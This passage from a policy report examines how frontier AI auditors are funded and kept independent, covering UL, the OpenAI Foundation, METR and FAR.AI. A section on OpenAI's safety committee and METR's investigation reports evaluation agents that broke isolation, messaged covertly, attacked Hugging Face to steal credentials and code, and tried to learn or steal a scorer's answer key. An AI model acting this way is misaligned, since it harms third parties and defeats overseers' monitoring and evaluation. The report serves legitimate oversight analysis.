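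Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, most of which goes to chips and data centres. Koivula and Tlaie cite capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave a more recent figure in February 2026, when it forecast its capital spending for that year.

| Capital spending in a year | Contribution at 0.05% |
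|---|---|
| $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million |
| $175–185 billion (Alphabet's forecast for 2026) | $87.5–92.5 million |

Alphabet's actual contribution would be lower, because it also builds data centres for its search engine and cloud customers. Even so, the sums are large for a field with a few hundred specialists. Five developers that each spent $100 billion would together pay $250 million a year, not far short of the PCAOB's fee.

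However, capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computing power records the rent as a running cost, and the chips appear in the accounts of the cloud company that owns them. Two developers could therefore train similar models and owe very different amounts. A charge on all spending on computing, rented or owned, would be harder to avoid, though private companies would have to disclose more.

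In August 2026, Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and head of the nonprofit AVERI, suggested another option besides pooled funding: a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. He was most confident that any explicit policy would be better than drifting into developer funding and weak standards, and he cited financial auditing as a warning.

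Under this rule, a developer would pay for its own audit, but someone else would choose the auditor, as in Gujarat's revised scheme. Whoever chose the auditor would also have to set the fee, because a developer that negotiated it could leave the auditor too little money for a thorough job.

### Free riding, antitrust and control

Developers can free ride on a voluntary fund. Good assessments make the whole industry more credible and produce methods that any developer can use, so a developer that doesn't contribute can still benefit while saving tens of millions of dollars. The fund could assess only its contributors, but then the developers with the most to hide could avoid scrutiny by not joining. In accounting, a company cannot opt out while its shares are listed. A legislature could similarly make payment a condition of selling a frontier model. Koivula and Tlaie suggest relying on lower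 insurance premiums for assessed companies and clearer liability for harm. They acknowledge that insurance is harder to arrange for global, systemic risks than for car accidents.

Under "pay but not select", each developer pays for its own audit but does not choose the auditor, so no developer can free ride on others for the cost of its audit. But unless the law requires an audit, a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can go without an audit. These payments also would not cover shared work such as writing standards and re-checking audits, which the compulsory fee funds in accounting.

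Competitors that pool money to hire assessors risk violating antitrust law, because they may end up agreeing on how much to pay and whom to use. Such an agreement could be illegal if it held down assessors' fees or shut out a critical assessor, or if the developers exchanged confidential spending and release plans. Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent nonprofit administrator partly to address this risk. Nonprofit status alone would not prevent liability. In 1982 the Supreme Court held a nonprofit, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, liable under antitrust law because officials on one of its committees had arranged an official letter that cast doubt on a competitor's boiler safety device. One of those officials worked for a leading manufacturer. An AI fund could reduce the risk by excluding contributors from the selection of assessors and preventing them from seeing one another's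 business data. If a law set the fee and the method of selection, developers would not need to agree on either.

Large contributors could also gain control over a voluntary fund. If five developers paid equal amounts, each would supply 20% of the fund's income, a share larger than other professions consider safe for an auditor's independence. A developer could threaten to leave after a harsh report, and the fund might respond by choosing gentler assessors. Binding commitments for several years would weaken that threat, as would donations from foundations, which Koivula and Tlaie would welcome.

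A compulsory fee would remove the threat, but somebody would have to approve the budget. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that a government could shrink the fund without repealing the law that created it. Under "pay but not select", companies pay for their audits but don't choose the auditors, so there is no central audit budget for a government to cut. Whoever selects the auditors could still send a weak one to a favoured company. Choosing by lottery would prevent that, but another body would first have to approve the auditors in the pool.

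## Nonprofits that own shares in the business: Underwriters Laboratories and OpenAI

A nonprofit can also fund itself by owning shares in a company, collecting dividends and selling some of the shares when it needs cash. It then doesn't need donors, a compulsory fee or government approval of its budget, but its income depends on the company's success.

UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit that writes product safety standards, owns most of UL Solutions, a company that tests products. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owned about a quarter of it in October 2025. Part of the Foundation's job is to stop OpenAI from releasing dangerous models.

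### From one laboratory to three organisations

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in 1894 as part of the Underwriters Electrical Bureau, a nonprofit backed by fire insurers. The insurers had to pay when electrical goods, which were then new, burned down a building, so they had a direct interest in accurate testing. Brundage and colleagues hope insurers will have the same interest in accurate testing of AI. For more than a century, UL researched hazards, wrote standards and tested manufacturers' products as a single nonprofit.

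UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025) describes how UL then split. In 2012 the nonprofit moved its testing, inspection and certification into a company, now called UL Solutions. In 2021 it moved its standards work into a second nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement. The original nonprofit kept the research and is now called UL Research Institutes. It is the sole member of UL Standards & Engagement, which is roughly the nonprofit equivalent of owning it.

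All three do some work on AI.

| Organisation | Form | Main work | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL Research Institutes | Nonprofit | Safety research | Its Digital Safety Research Institute studies harms from AI and other digital technology |
| UL Standards & Engagement | Nonprofit | Standards | UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products |
| UL Solutions | Listed company | Testing and certification | AI safety certification, launched in 2025 |

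Under UL 4600, a vehicle's developer must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor must check the argument. The standard does not set a driving test for the vehicle to pass. UL Solutions and its competitors can sell this kind of assessment.

### How the shares pay for standards

UL Solutions went public on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares, so it received the money instead of the company. Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that represented UL Solutions, values the offering at $1.08 billion. The nonprofit sold another 23 million shares at $49 each that September, according to UL Solutions, and about 14.4 million at $78 each in December 2025. The three sales raised roughly $3.3 billion before the banks' fees.

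According to UL Solutions' *Proxy Statement*, the nonprofit still held 123.8 million shares in March 2026. That was 61.5% of the company, worth about $9.7 billion at the December price. The nonprofit had about 94% of the votes because each of its shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one.

In 2025 UL Solutions paid a dividend of 13 cents a share each quarter. At that rate the nonprofit's remaining shares would earn it about $64 million a year, which is more than FASB's whole budget for 2026. If the nonprofit had invested all $3.3 billion from its share sales and spent 4% of it a year, it would have about another $130 million a year that didn't depend on UL Solutions.

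A new AI standards body would find this model hard to copy. UL spent 118 years building its laboratories and reputation before it moved its testing into a company. An AI testing company set up by a nonprofit today could have very little to sell, even if the nonprofit owned all of it.

### Does the split keep the standards writer independent?

UL comes closer to the proposed division of labour than any other organisation. But the standards nonprofit owns most of the testing company, so it still gains when manufacturers buy more certification.

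A new AI standard could add a lot to the value of the nonprofit's shares. UL Solutions (2026) reported a profit of $345 million on revenue of $3.05 billion in 2025, and its December share price was about 49 times its earnings per share. If a new standard created enough certification work to raise annual profit by $10 million, and investors valued that extra profit like the rest, the company would be worth about $490 million more and the nonprofit's shares about $300 million more.

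This interest could bias a standard in either direction. Frequent and expensive re-tests would bring in more fees from each customer, while a standard that was easy to pass might attract more customers. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from a demanding standard that the nonprofit ignored its financial interest.

Competition limits the problem, because other laboratories can also test against UL standards and would win some of any new business. UL Solutions, in turn, tests against more than 4,000 standards, many written by other bodies. Committees that include manufacturers, regulators and users draft UL's standards, so the nonprofit's managers can't add a profitable test on their own. But testers also help write standards, and UL Solutions takes part in more than 1,300 standards panels and technical committees worldwide. Testers bring useful experience, but they also know which requirements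 their employer could charge for.

The split also left companies paying for their own audits, although UL Solutions has more than 80,000 customers and can afford to lose one that fails a test. About 99% of its 500 largest customers from recent years were still buying from it in 2024. This could be because of good service, the trouble of switching laboratories, or the company's reluctance to fail big clients.

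UL Solutions sells advice and software alongside certification, which raises a further concern about conflicts of interest, as Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron did. The company says it has processes for managing such conflicts, and it does not offer consulting to medical-device makers for whom it acts as an official certifier in the EU or the UK. A similar rule for AI would stop it from advising a developer on a system it was also certifying. Without one, UL Solutions could be tempted to be lenient with an AI company that also bought other services, such as its growing work for data centres.

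UL Standards & Engagement has enough votes to decide who sits on UL Solutions' board. Under an agreement with the company, it currently designates four of the 12 directors, including the chair. Its extra votes expire in 2031 at the latest, after which it will need more than half of the shares to be sure of control. UL Solutions warns in its prospectus that other investors have little influence until then, and that having two classes of stock may lower the share price because some index funds will not buy such companies. Keeping control may therefore reduce the money the nonprofit can raise for standards.

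Each time the nonprofit sells shares, it has less of a financial stake in how much certification UL Solutions sells. The nonprofit owned the whole company before the listing and could eventually sell its remaining shares. It would then be a standards body with a large endowment and no testing business, which is closer to what supporters of the split have in mind.

### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

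OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.

The board used that control in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), within three days nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had promised them jobs. Two days later, Altman returned as chief executive under a new board. The old board had the legal power to dismiss him, but using it might have left the nonprofit in control of a company with hardly any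 staff.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC and free it from the nonprofit's control. Former employees and outside experts wrote an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* summarises the letter as arguing that the existing structure required OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, and that the attorneys general could enforce that duty for the public. Directors of a PBC would have to weigh the mission against stockholders' returns. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the two attorneys general negotiated terms over the following months.

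The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the final terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives a shorter version. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

- **Control:** The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs its approval to change the mission or sell the business.
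- **Safety decisions:** On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- **Power to stop a release:** The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- **Separate directors:** The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, a second Foundation director had to be in the same position.
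- **Resources:** The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other help it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- **Outside scrutiny:** The company must publish a report on its mission every year. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission.

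Although these terms are much stricter than Delaware's ordinary rules for a PBC, the rule on safety decisions leaves directors a lot of room. It forbids them from citing profit but does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a director who favoured an early release could argue that people would benefit from having the model sooner. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The article quotes Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

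### A very rich charity with little cash

The Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake that OpenAI's *Our structure* valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Investors' returns were no longer capped.

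The Foundation's tax filing valued its shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The $167 billion total made it the country's largest charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Ebrahim (2026) cautions that such figures are estimates, because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly. A funding round in March 2026 raised the company's value to $852 billion. The campaign group Not For Private Gain estimates that new shares may have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

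UL's nonprofit gets cash from its shares by selling them on a stock exchange and collecting dividends. The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away $41 million that year. It has since sped up, approving $1 billion in grants and paying out several hundred million over the eight months to December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That is only 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, which would have to pay out about 5% a year.

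The size of the Foundation's stake creates a conflict of interest that its grants can hide. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. If its safety committee delays a model and the share price falls, the Foundation may have less money for medical research. On paper, the mission-only rule addresses this by requiring directors to ignore the financial interests of all stockholders, including the Foundation, when they make safety decisions.

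### The safety committee's first year

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is the testimony of its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in a lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not give enough detail to show how long the delays lasted or what risks prompted them.

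Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a clause-by-clause review of the agreement. Two advocacy groups wrote the review, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. Both groups oppose the restructuring, but draw much of their evidence from the trial transcript and OpenAI's technical reports.

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Attorneys general from several states wrote in an August letter that the agents aimed to steal an answer key so they could cheat on their own safety evaluation (Iowa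 Attorney General, 2026).

OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Earlier, on 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI patched it and resumed testing. The company's system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

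Neither OpenAI nor the Foundation has publicly explained what the safety committee knew at the time. OpenAI says the committee will oversee the investigation. The committee's authority formally covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have set conditions for the tests. But its best-known power, halting a release, could not have prevented the damage, which happened before there was anything to release. To step in earlier, the committee would have needed somebody to tell it about the warnings in June.

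Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The agreement gives the Foundation's board the right to demand staff from the company, so the board could fix this shortage. But employees on loan might hesitate to criticise managers they will later return to.

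The committee also relies on rules that the company writes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when OpenAI considers a model safe enough to release. As of September, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, although it calls for a review at least once a year. OpenAI promised an update after the Hugging Face attack and paused some training of its next model, Astra, until it had better security. In May it had also published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. The older framework commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators, while under the newer one OpenAI only "may" seek outside input. Not For Private Gain points out that California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so the penalty applies to the weaker commitment.

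*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, notes that California's attorney general is investigating the attack. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents.

### OpenAI's defence and its critics' case

OpenAI argues that the new structure lets it raise money and keep skilled staff while the Foundation stays in charge. It defends the shared directors as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". This defense has some merit, because two boards with different members could give the company contradictory instructions, and the events of 2023 showed how quickly a board can lose the support of a company's staff.

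Internal overseers also avoid outside evaluators' dependence on the company for access. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors get, plus any further information they receive on safety. His committee can also stop a release, which an outside evaluator can only advise against.

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second separate director and put him on the safety committee. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, and the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he now stays out of all the center's model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. The appointment strengthened the committee, but the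 government's evaluations lost one of the few people qualified to work on them.

Critics accept that the final deal was better than the original plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it a substantial improvement, though still contrary to the charity's mission. The critics' main objection is that the people who are supposed to supervise the company also run it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation could replace the company's directors if they made a reckless decision, but most of those voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

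Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors who joined in July lead Nubank and the bank BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

The critics have not shown that money influenced any particular safety decision, and they can't easily do so because the committee's deliberations and the contract that defines its approval rights are private. The annual public report could settle some of these questions, but the agreement does not require it to list the committee's decisions. The company had not published its first report when Not For Private Gain wrote in September.

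### Two kinds of conflict

| | UL Standards & Engagement | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Company it controls | UL Solutions | OpenAI Group PBC |
| Share of the company | 61.5% (March 2026) | About 26% (October 2025) |
| Means of control | About 94% of the votes | Sole right to appoint directors |
| Value of its holdings | About $9.7 billion (December 2025) | About $167 billion, including rights to more shares (end of 2025) |
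| What it judges | Other firms' products, through its standards | The safety of its own company's models |

UL's nonprofit writes rules for thousands of manufacturers in which it has no stake, so it has little reason to protect any one of them. Competitors, regulators and insurers can also read its standards and object to poor ones. The OpenAI Foundation judges a single company, which supplies nearly all its wealth, and does so mostly in private. Its committee may still be a useful internal check, like a good audit committee at an ordinary company, but the public would also need another evaluator to know whether OpenAI's models are safe. OpenAI seems to agree to some extent, because after the Hugging Face attack it urged California to add independent audits to its AI safety law.

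The Foundation could reduce its conflict of interest without giving up control. Its right to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N, not its ordinary shares. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, which it reportedly plans to do by 2027, the Foundation could gradually sell its ordinary shares, invest the money elsewhere and keep the Class N stock. Its grants would then no longer depend on OpenAI's share price. UL's nonprofit can't do the same, because its votes come with the shares it would sell. OpenAI, however, presents the Foundation's financial interest in its growth as a strength of the structure.

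Anthropic separated control from ownership in a different way. According to the Future of Life Institute, the five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and the trust has the power, phased in over time, to choose a majority of the directors. But a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change this arrangement, whereas the OpenAI Foundation loses its Class N rights only if its own board gives them up.

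## METR: a nonprofit evaluator that takes no company money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and tries to determine whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced its separation in 2023. METR accepts no money from developers, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of the company whose models it judges.

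Like any outside evaluator, METR still depends on developers for access. It publishes a good deal about the terms of that access, so its work shows how much pressure remains on an evaluator that takes no fees.

### Donations and free tokens

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK government's AI Security Institute also contributes, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

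METR's ban on company money also covers donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. This probably costs METR a lot, since many of those employees own valuable shares and some would like to fund safety research. METR's wording of the rule for donors doesn't mention investors or former employees, who may own just as many shares. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR also promises to reduce other conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant assessment.

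METR reported on its *Updates* page for 14 August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the previous six months, which donors may pay over several years. In its published reviews, METR has agreed with Anthropic more than once that the risk from Anthropic's then-current models was low. A sceptic might suspect METR of leaning towards alarming conclusions because some of its donors also support other work on catastrophic risks from AI, but these reviews don't fit that suspicion well.

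Developers give METR a significant number of free tokens, the small pieces of text by which they measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, which saves it money. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, METR estimates that it spent roughly $400,000 of free credit on that investigation alone. It could have afforded to pay this, since $400,000 is less than 0.6% of its new commitments, but it could not have bought access to OpenAI's internal records without OpenAI's agreement.

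### A critical review in two versions

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the models. In May, METR reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

METR complained mainly about the survey, which had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. The argument also concentrated on full automation and missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before then.

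METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also published its criticism, which a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic could have left out.

METR wrote two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise its report. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the updated version covers the changes METR expected. Each has an appendix listing the differences. METR recommends reading the original, and promised a further review if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinion. METR (2026) had done much the same in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

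Keeping the original report matters for accountability. A developer can improve its report by correcting it after seeing a reviewer's comments, but the public also needs to know what the developer was prepared to publish without the reviewer. If METR had released only the updated version, readers would have learned less about how carefully Anthropic had reasoned the first time.

METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

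Anthropic's next risk report, in August, shows the value of access to such material, because METR could compare the public version with the private one. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two "plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

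### What Anthropic removed

On the same day, 5 November 2026, METR published a larger study. It had spent August to October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on its own progress and interviews with researchers. It could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

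Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as three.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR used the right to disclose removals in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

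The redactions greatly limit what readers can check. METR's main public analysis uses scores from many benchmarks and finds that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.9. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks varies, the same data give factors from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling. METR thought that most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. Some of its reasons for settling on a factor of about two are in the material that Anthropic removed, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

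Anthropic defended the redactions as necessary to keep other developers from speeding up too. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. The defence is partly reasonable, because details of how to accelerate AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But those details are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell whether it made a particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons.

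In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He suggests that Congress should demand the full version, which would let someone outside the company check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

Some assessments lose less. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was METR's pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The November study dealt with how Anthropic improves its models, which is probably the information a developer most wants to protect. If so, evaluators will find it hardest to publish evidence about how fast AI is improving itself.

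### What OpenAI left out of scope

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about its data and pointed out gaps. OpenAI also gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts of the agents' work. METR concluded from this material that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas state attorneys general had described the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key.

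OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. The team could therefore describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training, which anyone trying to prevent it in the next model would need to know.

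OpenAI, like Anthropic, could remove non-public information, but it had agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI also let METR quote only thirty of the more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning that appeared in a private report, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

The limits on scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. METR could state that OpenAI had removed no other important information, but that assurance covers only the questions METR had permission to investigate. METR sensibly listed the main exclusions at the start of its report. Without that list, the assurance could have given readers the impression that METR had examined everything.

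### Access as a source of pressure

METR admits that its need for access influenced the report on OpenAI. OpenAI commented on more than redactions, and METR made corrections and changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". In a footnote, METR explains that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and negotiations over redactions, but METR stands by its substantive claims.

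METR has no future contracts to lose by reporting honestly, but a developer could still refuse it access, and access to another developer wouldn't replace what it lost. Philanthropic funding doesn't reduce that loss, but it allows METR to survive it, because METR could still pay its staff and study public models. A firm that depended on the developer's fees would lose its income as well as its access.

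METR has not visibly lost access to Anthropic by criticizing it. Three months after the critical review in May, Anthropic opened its internal research data to METR. By October it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Developers have some reason to tolerate criticism, because a report from an evaluator that never objects has little value to them, and dropping METR after a bad review would look suspicious. But this evidence covers only a few months and one developer, which volunteered. A company that expects a damning report can avoid one by not inviting METR, and outsiders can't see whether an evaluator softened its wording to keep a relationship.

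Access also obliges METR to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, covering unreleased models, its relationships with AI companies and its funding. A leak would give developers a good reason to stop giving METR access. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

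### Whether METR is an auditor

In its 2024 post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Whether it took on such a role later would depend partly on whether companies gave it the necessary access.

By September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing a much bigger role for evaluators such as METR. He wanted every frontier developer to host evaluators who would verify that it kept its safety commitments, and he compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

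Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if the independence rules for accountants applied to METR, the whole organisation would probably have to step aside from evaluating Anthropic.

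Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it. The OpenAI investigation also lends some support to the point about staff, since its three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The effect of the social ties is harder to judge. They are a reason to want a second evaluator with different ties, but METR's public criticism of Anthropic suggests that it has kept its independence.

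Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's rules cover the financial conditions, but operational independence is much harder for an evaluator that needs the company's models, data and staff to do its work.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues instead that it is too early to talk of auditing, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and the methods for measuring the risk are not settled. She thinks outside investigators should work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Cotra works at METR and took part in the OpenAI investigation, but she wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

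One of her reasons is that published evidence lets other people evaluate the evaluator. If METR publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a lazy or friendly one. If it publishes its evidence and methods, a rival can find the mistakes, and developers will have a harder time getting away with hiring a lenient evaluator. Publication could then serve some of the same purpose as the surprise re-checks in Gujarat. Writing in September, Cotra thought the OpenAI report had come fairly close to the ideal, although it did not include METR's prompts or code. By the same standard, the heavily redacted November study fell well short.

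### FAR.AI and the case for charging

FAR.AI, another nonprofit that does AI safety research, chooses to take developers' money. *We are committed to transparency* explains that FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates, where practical, so that it doesn't subsidise private companies. Governments and other nonprofits may get a discount or free help. FAR.AI limits its total income from for-profit developers to 10% of its annual revenue, including money from charities acting on a developer's behalf.

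| | METR | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| What developers provide | Free tokens and access, but no money | Fees at market rates |
| Limit on their money | Total ban, including employees' donations | 10% of annual revenue |
| Work on unreleased models | METR publishes its findings after the developer's redactions | Confidentiality agreements often prevent public comment |
| Right it keeps | To disclose that redactions occurred and whether they mattered | To publish non-confidential insights and comment freely on public models |

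The argument for charging is that developers should pay for testing because they create the risk and can afford it. If a charity tests their models for free, its donors cover a business expense, and the charity has less money for research that no company would buy. METR could reply that its evaluations serve the public, so they aren't a gift to the developer.

Whether donations to METR subsidize AI companies depends on the work they fund. Anthropic would have had little reason to buy a review that found its risk report unconvincing, so the donors who paid for that review were not saving Anthropic an expense. But in 2026 METR staff spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Companies routinely pay for security testing, so this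 work is closer to a subsidy, even though METR published an account of it.

The argument for evaluating models for free is that even a small fee gives the developer some influence. FAR.AI's limit should keep that influence weak because it covers all developers combined, while other professions apply a similar limit to each client. FAR.AI also says that it has turned down contracts that would restrict its right to publish, and that it won't withhold results just because they could hurt a company competitively.

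A low limit also restricts how much growth fees can fund. FAR.AI needs at least nine dollars from other sources for every dollar it takes from developers, so $5 million of paid testing would require at least another $45 million, mostly from donors if its fundraising stayed the same. A large market in paid AI evaluations could not work under this limit. The limit suits a research charity that does some testing alongside its research, and it may also help the charity avoid the tax problem of the nonprofit that mainly tested drugs for their makers.

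The public learns more from METR's work on unreleased models than from FAR.AI's, partly because METR doesn't take payment from the companies. A client who pays for a service usually expects to own the results, and FAR.AI sometimes assigns the client the intellectual property. METR can more easily refuse such terms because it has no sale to lose. Payment isn't the whole explanation, since an evaluator could charge a fee and still insist on METR's redaction terms, and METR could work free under a contract that kept everything secret.

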